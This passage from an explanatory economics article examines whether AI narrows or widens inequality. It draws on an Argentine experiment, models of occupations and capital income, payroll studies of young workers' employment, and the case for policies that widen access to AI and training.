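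Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated both forces for real occupations in a 2026 paper that Lichtinger summarizes. They built an index of how far AI could lower the expertise needed to enter each occupation, and added it to a model of the whole economy. Easier entry tended to narrow wage differences, but productivity gains tended to widen them because the predicted gains were larger in occupations that already required more expertise. Lichtinger expects the balance to vary across the economy. In their model of the labour market, Althoff and Reichardt also emphasize that AI can make tasks simpler.

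These predictions depend on people being able to move into different jobs. AI can help someone write a report, but it doesn't provide a licence or money for rent during a job search. In the Argentine experiment, the researchers gave less educated participants the same task as everyone else, but in the labour market an employer would have to hire them before they could do that work.

### When the employer needs nobody

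Lichtinger doesn't dispute the results of the Argentine experiment and similar ones, but objects to treating them as evidence that AI will reduce inequality. Everyone in each experiment did the same task, whereas people in the economy do different tasks, and AI helps much more with some than with others. If it greatly raises output in well-paid office work but does little for cleaners and waiters, pay differences between occupations could grow even as performance within each occupation becomes more equal.

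Something similar could happen within a profession. In Lichtinger's example, a junior lawyer drafts memos while a partner looks after clients and plans legal strategy. An experiment that gave both of them a memo to write might find that AI helped the junior more. But AI can also draft memos on its own, so the firm may decide it needs fewer juniors. Experiments that give people a tool and measure their work can't detect such a drop in hiring.

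AI could narrow the pay gap between more and less educated workers while lowering pay for both. Suppose a less educated clerk's reply to a customer is worth $5 to the employer without AI and $10 with it, while a more educated clerk's reply is worth $7 without AI and $10.50 with it. AI has shrunk the gap from $2 to $0.50, or by three quarters, as in the Argentine experiment. Now suppose the AI could write a reply worth $8 by itself. The clerks then add only $2 and $2.50 to what the AI can do alone. If pay reflects what each person adds, the pay gap also shrinks by three quarters, but both clerks earn much less than before.

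If the AI alone could produce only $2 worth of work, the clerks would add $8 and $8.50, and both would be better off. An experiment comparing people with and without AI would give the same results in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how well the AI does alone, which Cruces and colleagues don't report. Stronger models make the first case more likely for tasks like this one, though employers may still want a person to take responsibility for the answer.

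Lower costs can also create work. If each reply costs less, the employer may answer customers it used to ignore, and may need more clerks. An experiment with a fixed task can't measure this effect either.

### The owners' share

Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, thinks AI may well narrow the pay gap between novices and experts, but argues that total inequality could still rise because wages are only part of income. When AI takes over a worker's task, some of the money that went to wages goes to the owners of capital instead, and wealthy households own most capital.

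Leigh draws on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues, in which automation raises the return on wealth. Wealthier households receive more of the gain and can reinvest it, so the wealth gap compounds. Leigh also raises a concern specific to AI. Factories that switched to electricity bought their own machines, but most businesses now rent AI from a few companies, which could charge the rest of the economy for access as a toll road owner charges drivers.

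In that case, the experiment's results could be accurate for workers but misleading as a guide to overall inequality. Suppose a firm pays two workers $2,000 and $1,200 a month and its owner makes $1,800. If AI raises the second worker's pay to $1,600 and the owner's income to $4,400, the pay gap between the workers halves, but their combined share of the firm's income falls from 64 to 45 percent.

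How far this happens depends partly on competition. If many companies offer similar models, they will have trouble charging high prices, so more of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI and their customers. It also depends on how much of the gain workers can claim, because when a worker produces more for the same salary, the employer receives the benefit. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it.

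### The case for optimism

In 2024, Autor supported the hope that AI could be "skill-democratizing" with the example of nurse practitioners, American nurses with additional training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors did. Technology made this easier by giving them better information, but they also needed the training and changes in the law. Cruces and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson for the idea of AI as an "expertise-leveling" technology that could change who is qualified for which jobs.

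The Argentine experiment supports the first step of this argument, since less educated people with the assistant did better than more educated people without it. It provides no evidence that employers would give them better jobs as a result. In the invented town, the optimistic view matches the rows where shop workers can switch jobs. Lichtinger's warning matches the row where they can't, or a case where the report-writing job no longer exists. The same technology could produce any of these outcomes, depending on how employers and governments respond.

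### Employment so far

If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, employment data should show it. The data show little sign of this for workers in general, but some for the youngest workers.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, after accounting for events that affected a whole firm. Employment of more experienced workers in those occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated where AI tends to automate work rather than help people do it. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the same economists estimated that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

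They found that firms had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and much less by changing pay. This makes it harder to judge inequality from wages. If a firm stops hiring low-paid beginners, the pay of its remaining employees becomes more equal, while the people it would have hired may earn nothing.

Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or in moves out of work in occupations more exposed to AI. Their estimates pointed towards fewer postings and more job losses, but were precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement. Workers nonetheless put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20 percent on average. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared industries in Europe and the United States. Industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth, but AI use had no clear link with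 employment.

These findings are compatible with the payroll results. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of most occupations, so even a sharp fall in their employment would barely change the total. Firms can also reduce junior employment without layoffs by leaving positions unfilled.

Whether AI caused the fall is harder to establish. In an earlier paper from 2025, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment dropped sharply at American firms that had adopted generative AI, compared with firms that hadn't, while senior employment hardly changed. In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots did not drive the decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations. Leigh, who cites the Danish study, also cites an Australian government report that found entry-level employment had mostly held up. He mentions American research suggesting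 that remote work may be to blame, because it makes beginners harder to train and supervise. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results held when they left out jobs that people can do remotely, which counts against the remote-work explanation.

All of this evidence concerns age and experience, and none of these studies tests whether AI has changed the return to education. A 23-year-old programmer with a degree is a junior worker but would belong to the higher-education group in the Argentine experiment. If AI mainly reduces openings for young graduates, it could narrow the average pay gap between graduates and others without improving the work of less educated people.

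### Arguments for policy

The experiment gives the most support to policies that extend access to AI. According to the formula, giving the assistant to another 10 percent of the lower-education group would shrink the education gap by 0.12 SD, while giving it to another 10 percent of the higher-education group would widen it by 0.08 SD. For work like the Argentine task, an employer with too few licences for everyone would also raise the total score most by giving them to less educated staff first. This choice would be both fairer and more productive if a point on the score is worth the same whoever earns it.

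The case for training is a little weaker. Lazer and colleagues found that 83 percent of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of users without it. But employers probably train the people whose jobs suit AI best. The Argentine experiment can't show whether training helps, because everyone who got the assistant also got the tutorial. A government considering a large training programme could find out cheaply by giving one group the tool alone and another the tool and a course.

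Employers might also reconsider which jobs require a degree. They could ask applicants to do a sample of the work with the AI they would have on the job, instead of judging them by their diplomas. But a 20-minute exercise is a narrow basis for hiring, and a degree may also indicate persistence or knowledge that matters when the AI is wrong.

More educated participants still did better in the follow-up without AI, and their knowledge may be what employers pay for as AI takes over the tasks that anyone can delegate to it. The result is therefore a poor argument for spending less on education.
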